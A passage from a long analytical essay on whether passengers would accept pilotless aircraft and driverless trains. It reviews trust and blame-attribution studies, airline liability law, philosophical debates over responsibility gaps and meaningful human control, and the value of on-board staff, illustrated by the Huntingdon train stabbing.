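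Renier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the severity of an algorithm's mistake did not affect people's aversion to it. Their result may differ because their participants had no clear evidence that the algorithm was better and earned nothing for choosing well.

### Landing at night in fog

The closest experiments on aircraft concern the autopilot. *From Fear to Trust*, a 2024 conference poster by Wynns and Amir, reports four studies of how safe people say they would feel. In the first, 885 people considered 12 air travel situations. Some read that a human pilot was flying, some that the autopilot was, and the rest were not told who was in control. People were most averse to the autopilot at night and in poor visibility, conditions in which Wynns and Amir say it has proven safety advantages.

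Two larger studies, with 1,191 and 1,240 people, used a landing at night in fog. People again felt less safe with the autopilot, regardless of their general anxiety, education or flying experience. Wynns and Amir do not appear to have published a full paper on these studies.

People may judge how hard a landing is for the autopilot by how hard it would be for a person. Fog stops a pilot from seeing the runway, but it does not block the radio beams that guide an automatic landing. The poster does not mention telling anyone about this advantage, so many respondents may have thought the autopilot was worse in fog. Wynns and Amir therefore kept the situation the same for everyone, but not people's beliefs about safety.

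In the fourth study, 1,208 people read that a human, an autopilot or the two working as a team would land the aircraft. People felt safer with the team than with the autopilot, and the researchers linked this to less worry that the pilot was not paying attention. Discomfort with autopilots may therefore be partly worry about the pilot who is supposed to monitor them. But the link is a correlation, and people who felt safer for another reason may also have worried less about the pilot.

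An airline could truthfully use the team description today, since pilots set up and monitor every automatic landing. The description would be false for an aircraft without pilots. Passengers on such an aircraft would have no inattentive pilot to worry about, but the study did not test how safe they would feel.

In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) asked 161 Americans and 137 Indians how willing they would be to fly with an empty cockpit and a pilot on the ground who could take over in an emergency. The questions covered 12 combinations of weather, wind and distance. Bad weather and strong wind made both groups less willing, while longer flights clearly reduced willingness only among Americans. Indians were more willing than Americans in every combination, and were mostly positive except about a long flight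 in snow and strong wind. Americans were mostly negative unless conditions were perfect.

These results resemble the ones for fog, but the researchers did not ask about the same flights with a human crew. People may dislike flying through a snowstorm whoever is at the controls. Ragbir and colleagues do cite two earlier studies in which both Americans and Indians preferred human pilots to autonomous or remotely controlled aircraft. They also cite Hughes and colleagues (2009), who found that people viewed an autopilot more negatively than human pilots, even when the autopilot came with a discount.

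The written comments suggest why an average accident rate might not reassure people. Of the comments on the autopilot's advantages, 64% of the American ones and 43% of the Indian ones were about less human error and fatigue. Of the comments on its disadvantages, 54% of the American ones and 80% of the Indian ones were about the absence of a human pilot, especially in an emergency. Someone with this worry could believe that the machine has fewer accidents overall and still expect it to fail in an emergency.

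### Fear, anger and dread

Some researchers think these attitudes come mainly from emotion. In two studies, Rice and Winter (2015, *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration*) asked people how they felt about different arrangements of pilots, including remote control, and how willing they would be to fly under each. In the statistical analysis, anger, fear and happiness helped explain the link between the arrangement and willingness to fly.

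In a survey of more than 400 Americans and Indians by Rian Mehta and colleagues, people were least comfortable with a cockpit that had an autopilot and no humans. Mehta, who has worked with Rice and Winter, likewise describes such perceptions as "predominantly based on emotion" (quoted in Dolan, 2018, *New research indicates airline passengers are not ready for autonomous cockpits*). Rice et al. (2020) cite several studies for the claim that willingness to use drones, driverless cars and autonomous aircraft depends heavily on emotion.

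A person who thinks an aircraft is likely to crash has good reason to fear it. To show that fear reflects more than a belief about risk, researchers would have to compare frightened and calm people who accept the same estimate of accident risk. Anger is harder to explain by perceived risk alone. Passengers might be angry because they think the airline is saving money at their expense, but that is a guess.

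Psychologists who study risk use the word "dread" for the reaction to hazards that seem deadly, catastrophic and beyond one's control. Air crashes fit this description, but they kill just as many people when a human is flying. Dread can therefore explain a preference for pilots only if a crash seems more frightening, or harder to prevent, with a machine in control. If it does, dread might also explain why Filiz and colleagues found more aversion to algorithms when the stakes were higher.

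News coverage might make self-driving cars seem more dangerous. Shariff and colleagues note that about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and that the death involving Uber's self-driving car received far more attention than any other.

### Algorithm aversion and a little control

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, they found that after people saw an algorithm make mistakes in predicting how well business school applicants would do, they preferred to rely on humans, even when this made the forecasts worse. Later researchers found a similar aversion in medicine, finance, hiring and even joke recommendations.

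An airline could therefore lose more passengers after a machine's mistake than after a pilot's similar mistake. The machine's mistake may not have to involve flying. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes an experiment in which a fault with the automatic oxygen masks lowered trust in all the other automated devices on an aircraft. In most cases, trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

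People sometimes prefer algorithms. In experiments discussed in Collins's *Algorithm aversion*, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, the opposite of what other researchers had predicted. The preference weakened when people could use their own estimate instead. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

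People interested in flying may also be harder to persuade than others. In a survey reported in AVweb's *Research*, 36% of the aviation site's readers said they would probably fly on an autonomous airliner, compared with 44% of all respondents. The readers may know more about what can go wrong, or may like having pilots.

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People relied on algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective and measurable, and less for tasks with serious consequences. In one experiment, 1.6% of people clicked on an advertisement for financial advice from an algorithm, and 1.8% clicked on one for advice from a human. The figures for dating advice were 0.5% and 2.1%.

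Landing an airliner is measurable but has very serious consequences, so these findings do not predict how people would react. An improvised landing on a river may seem to depend more on intuition than a routine landing. If so, people might be most reluctant to trust the machine in the emergencies it was installed to handle.

In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, one participant felt safe but still preferred to take over. Only 14 participants left comments, too few to show how common this preference is.

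Passengers on an aircraft have no controls, so an airline would have to give them some small power, such as a button to request a diversion, or give a pilot control on their behalf. The forecasting studies do not show whether control by somebody else would reassure people. They also involve little danger, because a small adjustment can only make a forecast slightly worse, while a mistaken override could kill people.

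### When a safety device causes the harm

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) studied how people react when something meant to protect them causes harm. According to Shariff and colleagues, people in this research awarded fire victims larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. Koehler and Gershoff call the reluctance to risk such harm betrayal aversion.

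They also offered people a choice of two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, and the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the first would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Participants were willing to choose the first. If everyone were exposed to the disease, and the vaccine's harm were no worse than the disease, that choice would harm 99 more people.

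An emergency machine is also likely to provoke betrayal aversion if it sometimes causes a crash, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. People might then prefer a system that saves fewer aircraft but never endangers one. But pilots are there to protect passengers too, and the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 killed everyone on board. Betrayal aversion therefore applies to pilots as well, and would favour them only if people thought betrayal by a human was less likely or less upsetting.

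Safety devices can also reassure people. *Safety systems culture and passengers willingness to fly in autonomous air taxis* describes an experiment in which Americans and Indians were more willing to fly in an autonomous air taxi if it had an automatic parachute for the whole aircraft. This would contradict the vaccine result only if participants thought the parachute might open by mistake and cause a crash.

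Shariff and colleagues fear that repeated promises of safety will make the first deaths feel like a betrayal, and suggest that makers of self-driving cars talk about convenience instead. Airlines would find this advice harder to follow, because a self-driving car lets a driver read or sleep, but airline passengers can already do both. A pilotless aircraft would offer them little besides safety and perhaps a cheaper ticket.

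### Doubting the figures

Castelo and colleagues recommend showing people evidence that an algorithm works better than a human. But they found that this may not work when a task seems subjective, because people are less likely to believe the evidence.

A person can reasonably refuse to fly on a pilotless aircraft even if they think it is probably safer. Suppose an airline says that its pilotless aircraft crash half as often as those with crews. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the pilotless aircraft crash five times as often. The expected risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 times the risk with a crew. Researchers who took the airline's figure for granted would see this passenger's refusal as aversion to algorithms.

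The first passengers would have good reason for some doubt, because the millions of flights needed to prove the safety figure would not have happened yet. Shariff and colleagues point out that the public would also have to accept self-driving cars before anyone could know how safe they are.

### Experiments still to run on trains and aircraft

Nobody appears to have described a crewed aircraft or train to one group of people and a crewless one with the same accident record to another, then compared how many in each group would board. The car experiments used overall accident rates, so they did not test whether people would accept a machine that was better specifically in emergencies.

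Researchers could ask people afterwards whether they believed the figures, but comparing only those who did would be misleading, because people who already like machines may be more likely to believe the figures. Researchers also cannot repeat the paid experiment on a real flight, because they would have to expose passengers to a crash risk set by the experiment.

In a more practical experiment, researchers would tell some people that the figure came from the airline, others that it came from the regulator, and others that it came from ten years of service. If the preference for a crew shrank as the source became more trustworthy, disbelief would explain at least part of that preference. Researchers could also vary whether a member of staff was on board and whether that person could take control, to separate the wish for company from the wish for an override.

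## Who is responsible when no human is in control

Passengers who accept that the machine is safer may still want a pilot on board so that someone is responsible for the flight. Aviation law gives this responsibility to the pilot in command, or commander, who is normally the captain on an airliner.

### The commander's authority in an emergency

Under ICAO's *Annex 2 — Rules of the Air* (2005), the international standard for how aircraft fly, the airline designates a commander for each flight. The commander has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", so the commander remains responsible while a co-pilot or autopilot is flying. The commander may break the rules if safety makes it absolutely necessary.

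The American rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, likewise makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the regulator a written report if asked. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who deviates from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible.

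A pilotless airliner would need the same freedom. If a fire broke out in the cabin, it might have to land on a closed runway or descend through altitudes assigned to other aircraft. A commander decides this on the spot, but the machine's designers would have to decide years earlier which rules it could break and when, and nobody can foresee every case. They could give it a general aim, such as saving as many lives as possible, but they would still have to choose how to weigh people on board against people on the ground.

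Eding Yi's World Economic Forum article proposes partly replacing the commander's authority with requirements that no international rule currently imposes. Regulators and operators would define which decisions the machine may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make alone in an emergency for people to review afterwards. The aircraft would record the information it received, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for choosing one. Regulators would also have to check that the machine's permission still made sense when the weather, the data or the software changed, and some person or organisation would have to be able to explain and correct its actions.

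The pilot in command does not have to be on board. On Joby's flights across the United States, that pilot was on the ground. An aircraft that nobody could redirect would be a bigger legal change, because no person would have final authority over it. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, would also require it to have special permission from each foreign country it flew over.

Railways divide this authority among more people. Signallers decide which trains may move, and on an unattended metro an authorised person has to approve a restart after the train stops for an obstacle. A driverless train therefore leaves a smaller legal gap than a pilotless aircraft would.

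### Who pays after a crash

Passengers' families can receive compensation even when nobody is to blame. The Montreal Convention of 1999, the main treaty on international flights, makes an airline liable if an accident kills or injures a passenger on board or while getting on or off (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*, 2004). The family does not have to prove that anybody made a mistake.

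Up to a threshold, the airline cannot exclude or limit this liability, although it may owe less if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the harm. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) raised the threshold to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights, a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. This was about $202,500 at the exchange rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). There are no financial limits for death or injury, according to the model ticket notice from the airline association IATA (2024). But when damages exceed the threshold, the airline can avoid paying the excess if it proves that neither it nor its staff or agents were at fault, or that somebody else was solely at fault.

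This defence could matter more without pilots. Suppose a crash causes a family a loss of $1 million. The airline owes the first $202,500 in any case. If a pilot's carelessness caused the crash, the airline also owes the remaining $797,500, because the pilot was its employee. If a machine made the fatal decision, the airline might be able to prove that it had bought, maintained and updated the machine with proper care. The family would then have to claim the rest from the manufacturer, and might have to show that the machine was defective, which could be hard if it handled emergencies better than any crew.

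No court has decided such a case yet. Governments could close the loophole by treating the machine's mistakes as the airline's own. An airline could also close it by promising passengers a higher threshold or unlimited liability, which the Convention allows.

The law has also long held railway companies liable for accidents without proof of fault. In 1838, Prussia made them liable for accidental injuries unless the victim was at fault or an unavoidable outside event caused the accident.

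Compensating a family after a fatal crash does not establish who should have acted differently. The Montreal Convention rules out punitive damages, so the airline's payment is not a punishment. Accident investigators explain what happened, but under international standards their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. If pilotless aircraft create a responsibility gap, it is therefore mainly a gap in answerability, because there may be nobody who can justify the fatal decision or who deserves blame for it.

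### The argument for keeping a human in control

Some people conclude from this that a human has to stay in control. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a decision on board kills people, somebody must be answerable for it.
2. A machine cannot be answerable.
3. The people who made and operate the machine neither foresaw nor controlled its decision, so they are not answerable either.
4. A human must therefore stay in control.

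The claim about makers and operators comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argued that nobody can predict, even in principle, what a machine that learns will do, so it would be unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. He did not conclude that a human must stay in control.

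Robert Sparrow came closer to that conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought neither the programmer nor the commanding officer could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Nor could the machine, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. His argument is weaker for airliners, because an army that sends out a weapon intends to kill people, whereas an airline does not.

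In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher added that people want to punish somebody who deserves it. If a robot causes the harm, there may be no such person, and people may turn on a scapegoat.

The aftermath of the Überlingen collision shows how strong the wish for somebody to blame can be. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the air traffic controller who had been on duty. Having a human in control gave people somebody to blame, but the controller was not the only one at fault. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of his company of negligent homicide.

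### Four kinds of responsibility gap

In this argument, "answerable" is a loose term. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that may be missing. The table applies them to an invented case of a pilotless airliner that lands on a busy road after its engines fail.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
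| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted that the machine would choose the road |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can give reasons to the people affected | The airline cannot tell the families why the machine chose it |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The regulator relied on tests that only the manufacturer understands |
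| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Each team of engineers assumed that another had tested landings on roads |

Having a pilot on board would not close all of these gaps. The pilot might deserve blame for failing to take over, but could not explain why the machine chose the road, what the regulator understood, or why nobody had tested such landings.

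Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that large organisations produce these gaps even without a machine that learns, because so many people contribute to a decision that no single person seems to be at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility also becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

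Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Each aircraft had two pilots, and MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, did not use machine learning. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Having humans in control in the cockpit did not lead to anyone at Boeing taking the blame for the deaths.

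### Must somebody be answerable for every death?

Nobody is responsible when lightning kills a walker. The same might be true of a crash if the machine had taken the best available action and no crew could have saved the aircraft. The argument for human control therefore depends on cases in which the machine chose badly. A machine that handled emergencies better than crews only on average would still sometimes choose badly.

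Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem even if they exist. He argues that people who worry about them have not made clear when the gaps occur or why they would be so bad.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons why it matters if no one can be held responsible. People who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people may lose faith that anyone can put wrongs right. The Montreal Convention largely solves the compensation problem on international flights. The incentive problem is more serious, but manufacturers and airlines have other reasons to avoid crashes. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, which cost Boeing far more than its 2021 settlement. Financial penalties cannot restore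 faith in justice, though, because a victim's family may believe that the company treats fines as a business expense.

Danaher later saw some value in responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some choices bring serious moral loss whatever a person does, and that delegating them to a machine can spare people some of the burden of choosing. For example, an aircraft whose engines have failed might be able to reach only a crowded beach or a rocky shore where most of its passengers would die. A pilot who chose between them and survived might feel guilty for life.

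Letting the machine decide spares the pilot the choice, but it moves some of the responsibility to the machine's designers. They determined, directly or through training, how it would weigh the people on the beach against its passengers. They also have less excuse than the pilot for choosing badly, because they had years to think about it and the pilot would have had seconds.

### Can a machine or its makers answer?

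Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility covers several practices, some of which we can direct at machines. For example, engineers can correct a machine after a mistake, and regulators can ban it. These measures protect future passengers, which is one purpose of punishing people. But they don't give a bereaved family someone who understands their loss and can regret causing it. A machine could produce an apology, but as far as we know, the apology would not be sincere.

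The claim that the makers neither foresaw nor controlled the decision is easier to dispute. It is strongest for a system that keeps learning in service. If the system stops changing before it enters service, its makers still could not predict every decision, but they could estimate how often it would fail.

Suppose a machine flew every airliner in the world and had one fatal accident per 10 million flights. At about 40 million flights a year, the manufacturer and regulators would expect four fatal accidents a year. They could not know which flights would crash, but they would have knowingly accepted the risk. Humans would have full control over the decision to put the machine into service, so we could ask those who made that decision whether they had good evidence, rejected a safer design because of its cost, or ignored warnings. If they had done nothing wrong, there may be nobody to blame,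 but they could still justify their decision.

In a related reply to Sparrow in 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that what matters morally is whether a machine distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that such replies underestimate what is new about artificial intelligence, and overlook the risk that designers will not have to account for their work or will fail to recognise their duties.

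Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would disrespect the child's parents if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They can reasonably expect him to acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

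Kiener concludes from this case that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have done. He then replaces the driver with software. Many people may be answerable in this version, because the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the staff who checked that it met the rules and the designers of its alerts all played a part.

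Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive and that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which excludes the unlucky driver. It is also less clear that a tester caused a crash than that the driver hit the child. Even if Kiener is right, a family that receives 200 partial explanations may be no better off than one that receives none.

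Kiener agrees that having so many answerable people creates practical difficulties. One solution is to name a single person to speak for all of them. European rules already require each airline to have an accountable manager, with the authority to ensure that its operations are funded and meet the required standards. Unlike a pilot on board, who might die in the crash, this manager could face the families and explain the airline's decisions. But the manager might know little about the software, so the manufacturer would need to name someone too.

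The argument for human control fails because makers and operators can be responsible for building, approving and using the machine, even if nobody foresaw its final decision. There may still be crashes where nobody deserves blame, but that is also true of aircraft with pilots.

### Meaningful human control without a pilot

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the demand for "meaningful human control", but it was unclear what this required. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace its actions to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

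Meaningful human control does not require a person to operate the controls. Suppose an airliner has to land without engines, and the machine flying it avoids a school playground because its designers wanted it to protect people on the ground. If a senior engineer also understood how the machine made such choices and accepted responsibility for them, the aircraft could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the cockpit. It would not be under human control in the ordinary sense, because nobody could decide what it did during the emergency.

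An aircraft with pilots can also fail to meet these conditions. On the 737 MAX, the MCAS software pushed the nose down when everyone on board needed the aircraft to climb, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The requirement that somebody understand the machine would be hard to meet with a neural network. An engineer may know how often it chooses a bad landing place in tests without knowing why. The requirement is fairly easy to meet if this counts as understanding, but few such systems would pass if the engineer had to explain each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that meaningful human control could help with all four responsibility gaps, but they present this as an outline for further work.

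The idea may also disappoint passengers who want somebody to be able to intervene during the flight. A well-designed machine may serve their interests, but nobody can override it if it makes a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a human nearby can make responsibility less fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had only limited control over. She compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that the crumple zone protects the people inside the car, while the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

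Air France Flight 447 is one of her examples. Another is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. The light went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, even though the valve had stuck open.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the collision, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

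The driver bore some of the responsibility. Her job was to watch the road, and she had a brake pedal and several seconds to use it. But American accident investigators also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause. Nobody who had designed her job was legally punished, although she was.

### Whom people blame

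Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, tested how people divide blame between a human and an AI. They analysed answers from 301 of the 321 British residents recruited for the first study, and from 988 of the nationally representative sample of 1,042 recruited for the second.

Each participant read about one of three arrangements, applied to both air traffic control and driving. The AI was a tool that did calculations for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager in full control. Participants rated how much they trusted the human and the AI from 1 to 10. They then read about a failure and rated how much they blamed each. After learning that the problem had been fixed, they rated their trust again.

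The table shows how the average ratings of the AI differed from those of the human in the representative sample.

| Rating | Air traffic control | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 2.5 points lower | 1.8 points lower |
| Blame for the failure | 0.5 points higher | 0.7 points higher |
| Trust after the problem was fixed | 2.3 points lower | 2.0 points lower |

The difference in trust was much larger than the difference in blame. When the AI was a tool, people trusted a human controller who had made a mistake (7.3) more than an AI that had not yet made one (6.3). The difference in blame was larger in the first study, at 1.1 points in both settings.

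People blamed the human more than the AI in one of the three arrangements, where the human supervised an AI trainee and failed to correct its mistake. This lowers the averages in the table, so the AI's extra blame in the other two arrangements must be larger than the table shows. If the three groups were about equal in size, that extra blame averaged more than 0.8 points in air traffic control and more than 1 point in driving.

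Elish's idea predicts this exception, but the exception does not prove that people blamed the supervisor unfairly. The supervisor was in charge and failed to intervene, so some blame may have been reasonable. Researchers could test this by giving the supervisor two seconds to react in one version and two minutes in another. If people blamed both supervisors equally, they would be ignoring how much control each really had.

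Mei and colleagues review earlier research on cars, which found a similar pattern. People blame a machine driver more than a human driver for the same mistake. When a human and a machine share the driving, people often blame the human more, as Awad and colleagues (2020) found when both made mistakes. As cars become more automated, people blame the driver less and the car more, and Bennett and colleagues (2020) found that they also blame manufacturers and government bodies more. So people do find someone or something to blame when a machine is driving. These experiments cannot settle whether that blame is deserved, because that is a moral question.

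In the first study, participants also rated honesty, defined as reporting decisions correctly without deceiving anyone or withholding information. The AI scored 1.7 points lower than the human in air traffic control and 1.2 points lower in driving. An airline that let its machine explain a crash might therefore not satisfy the victims' families, even if the explanation was accurate.

The study has several limits. Participants rated imaginary cases, and each rated both the human and the AI, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. They were not told that the AI was safer, so some of the distrust may reflect doubts about its ability. The study concerned air traffic controllers, who work on the ground, so it does not show how people would blame a pilot on board. One of the researchers works for NATS, the British air traffic control company, which was a partner in the project that funded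 the study.

### Would it be fair to keep a pilot on board to answer?

Suppose an airline keeps one pilot on an otherwise automatic aircraft, mainly so that someone can be held responsible for what it does. If the pilot has no override, blaming the pilot for the machine's decision makes no more sense than blaming a passenger. A higher salary would not change this, because although an employee can agree to pay for damage caused by someone else, that agreement does not make the employee guilty of the mistake.

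A working override gives the pilot real responsibility, but it also exposes them to blame whether or not they use it. If the aircraft crashes, people will ask why the pilot did not intervene or, if the pilot did, why they overruled a machine that handles emergencies better. The pilot could be blameless in either case, having made a reasonable decision with the information available.

The override may also cause more deaths that someone must answer for. In the earlier example, where the machine mishandled one emergency in 1,000, the override raised the number of disasters in 10,000 emergencies from 10 to about 25. It would be hard to defend the override to the victims' families as a way of taking responsibility seriously.

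It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the decisions they actually make. Under Annex 2, the commander must study the weather, the fuel requirements and the alternatives before a flight. At large American airlines, a dispatcher on the ground already shares responsibility with the commander for planning the flight and deciding whether it leaves. On a pilotless aircraft, the dispatcher could answer for the decision to depart, the manufacturer for how the machine handles emergencies, and the regulator for approving it.

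The law can also protect a person who sits near the controls. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company has to take responsibility for its driving. A similar rule for aircraft would let an airline keep a pilot on board without blaming the pilot for what the machine does, but the airline would then need a reason other than blame to keep one.

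## What people value in a human at the controls besides safety

An airline or railway could keep a person on board for reasons other than blame or accident rates. Passengers may want somebody to look after them, trust an operator who would die in the same crash, or think that only a human should choose when every option will hurt someone. Only some of these reasons require a person who can control the vehicle. For the others, a person on board without an override is enough, and that person cannot do harm by overruling a machine that is right.

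### Somebody to help

Lemonnier and colleagues interviewed only 30 people for the French study that linked unstaffed trains with abandonment, according to Borsci and colleagues, so the interviews show what people worry about but not how many share the worry. In the Netherlands, Arzer and colleagues (2024) held focus groups in which participants also looked for solutions to the problems they raised. Having staff on board ranked among the top solutions in every session. This is more informative than a survey question about whether staff matter, because participants compared staffing with other solutions.

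When somebody falls ill or becomes violent, or the train breaks down, an attendant who doesn't know how to drive can still explain what has happened, calm people, give first aid and lead passengers out. The attendant would need a few powers, such as opening the doors and calling the control centre, but none that override the machine's driving.

Drivers also do many small jobs that passengers rarely notice. DLR identified more than 100 tasks that drivers and on-board staff carry out, using official regulations and the staff's own accounts. In Helsinki, Hannu Karvonen and colleagues found that metro drivers made announcements, fixed small faults and watched for trouble outside the train. If a railway automates only the tasks in its rule book, it may not learn about the others until its first serious breakdown.

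Remote staff could take over some of this work. In Borsci and colleagues' survey, the odds of supporting automated trains were about 40% lower among people who cared more about having an operator on board, and about 44% higher among people who were more willing to accept remote communication instead. Better intercoms might persuade some passengers to accept automated trains, although people who already like automation may just be more willing to accept remote communication. Staff in a control centre can explain a delay or tell a passenger how to give chest compressions, but someone in the carriage still has to give them.

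On an airliner, the cabin crew already do most of the work of caring for passengers. American and European rules generally require one flight attendant for every 50 seats, and a pilotless airliner would presumably still carry them. The captain makes reassuring announcements in bad turbulence and has legal authority to restrain a violent passenger, but a senior flight attendant could take on both roles. Passengers' wish for care is therefore a weak reason to keep a pilot on an aircraft, though it is a good reason to keep staff on a long-distance train.

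People want staff on board partly because they care about the workers. The worry Lemonnier and colleagues heard most often was that railway workers would lose their jobs. A railway could address this worry by retraining drivers as attendants, which would also give passengers the help they want.

### A driver's cab with nobody in it

In July 2014, 50 students and professors at a rail summer school in Newcastle filled in a questionnaire about driverless trains. The respondents had an interest in railways, and most were not worried about using a driverless train, but 93% of the women and 72% of the men said it should still have a driver's cab. There were only 14 women, and the difference between the sexes would have disappeared if three of them had answered differently.

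A cab with working controls is useful because staff can drive a broken-down train from it to the next station, and an operator can put someone in it while passengers get used to a new line. Budapest, for example, had attendants on its automated Line 4 for the first year. A dummy cab, with no controls and no one inside, offers only reassurance. It takes up space and blocks the view along the track, which many passengers on driverless lines enjoy.

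Whether a dummy cab deceives people depends on what they believe about it. If the windows are dark and passengers assume a driver is inside, the operator benefits from a false belief, even if it never claimed to have a driver. The belief could also be dangerous, because in a fire passengers might wait for instructions from the cab or waste time knocking on its door.

A sign saying that the cab is empty would remove the deception, but it might also remove the comfort, unless people just like trains to look the way they always have. The Newcastle answers don't show which is true, because some respondents may have pictured a cab that a driver could use in an emergency. Researchers could ask passengers how safe they feel on a train with a cab, then tell half of them that the cab has no controls and ask again. If the comfort depends on believing that the cab has controls, an operator should spend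 the money on a real attendant.

### The stabbings near Huntingdon

On 1 November 2025 a man stabbed nine passengers and a member of staff on a high-speed train from Doncaster to London, soon after it left Peterborough. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Huntingdon train attacker convicted of attempted murder* (2026) describes passengers running away until they reached the end of the train and had nowhere left to go.

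The member of staff, Samir Zitouni, confronted the attacker. Barnes and Haygarth report in *Huntingdon train attacker guilty of attempting to murder 14 people* that he tried to fend the man off with a frying pan. One passenger used a toaster, and others blocked the way with trolleys and luggage. The Home Secretary told Parliament that a crew member had held the attacker up "for a sustained period of time" and stopped his advance through the train (Hansard (2025)). Zitouni suffered life-threatening wounds, but he and all the other victims survived.

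Zitouni had no part in driving the train. The train operator, LNER (2025), describes his job as supporting customers. His help required a person on board, and he could have given it on a train that drove itself.

The driver, Andrew Johnson, called the signaller, Rob Pape, and asked to make an unscheduled stop at Huntingdon. Pape moved the train off the fast line to a platform there, an unusual route for that service, according to the government's *Transport Secretary meets Huntingdon attack rail staff and first responders* (2025). Police were on board within eight minutes of the first emergency call. In Hansard's *Huntingdon Train Attack Debate* (2025), an MP says the stop shortened the attack by "several crucial minutes".

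A police exercise earlier that year suggests how much the driver's decision helped. In *Police rehearsed a knife attack scenario on a train line in March*, Brunt (2025) reports that the train in the exercise stopped between stations as soon as a passenger pulled the emergency cord, and that police took 25 minutes to reach it. The location and the police units probably differed, so the stop does not account for the whole 17-minute difference, but a train stopped in open country is clearly a bad place to be with an attacker.

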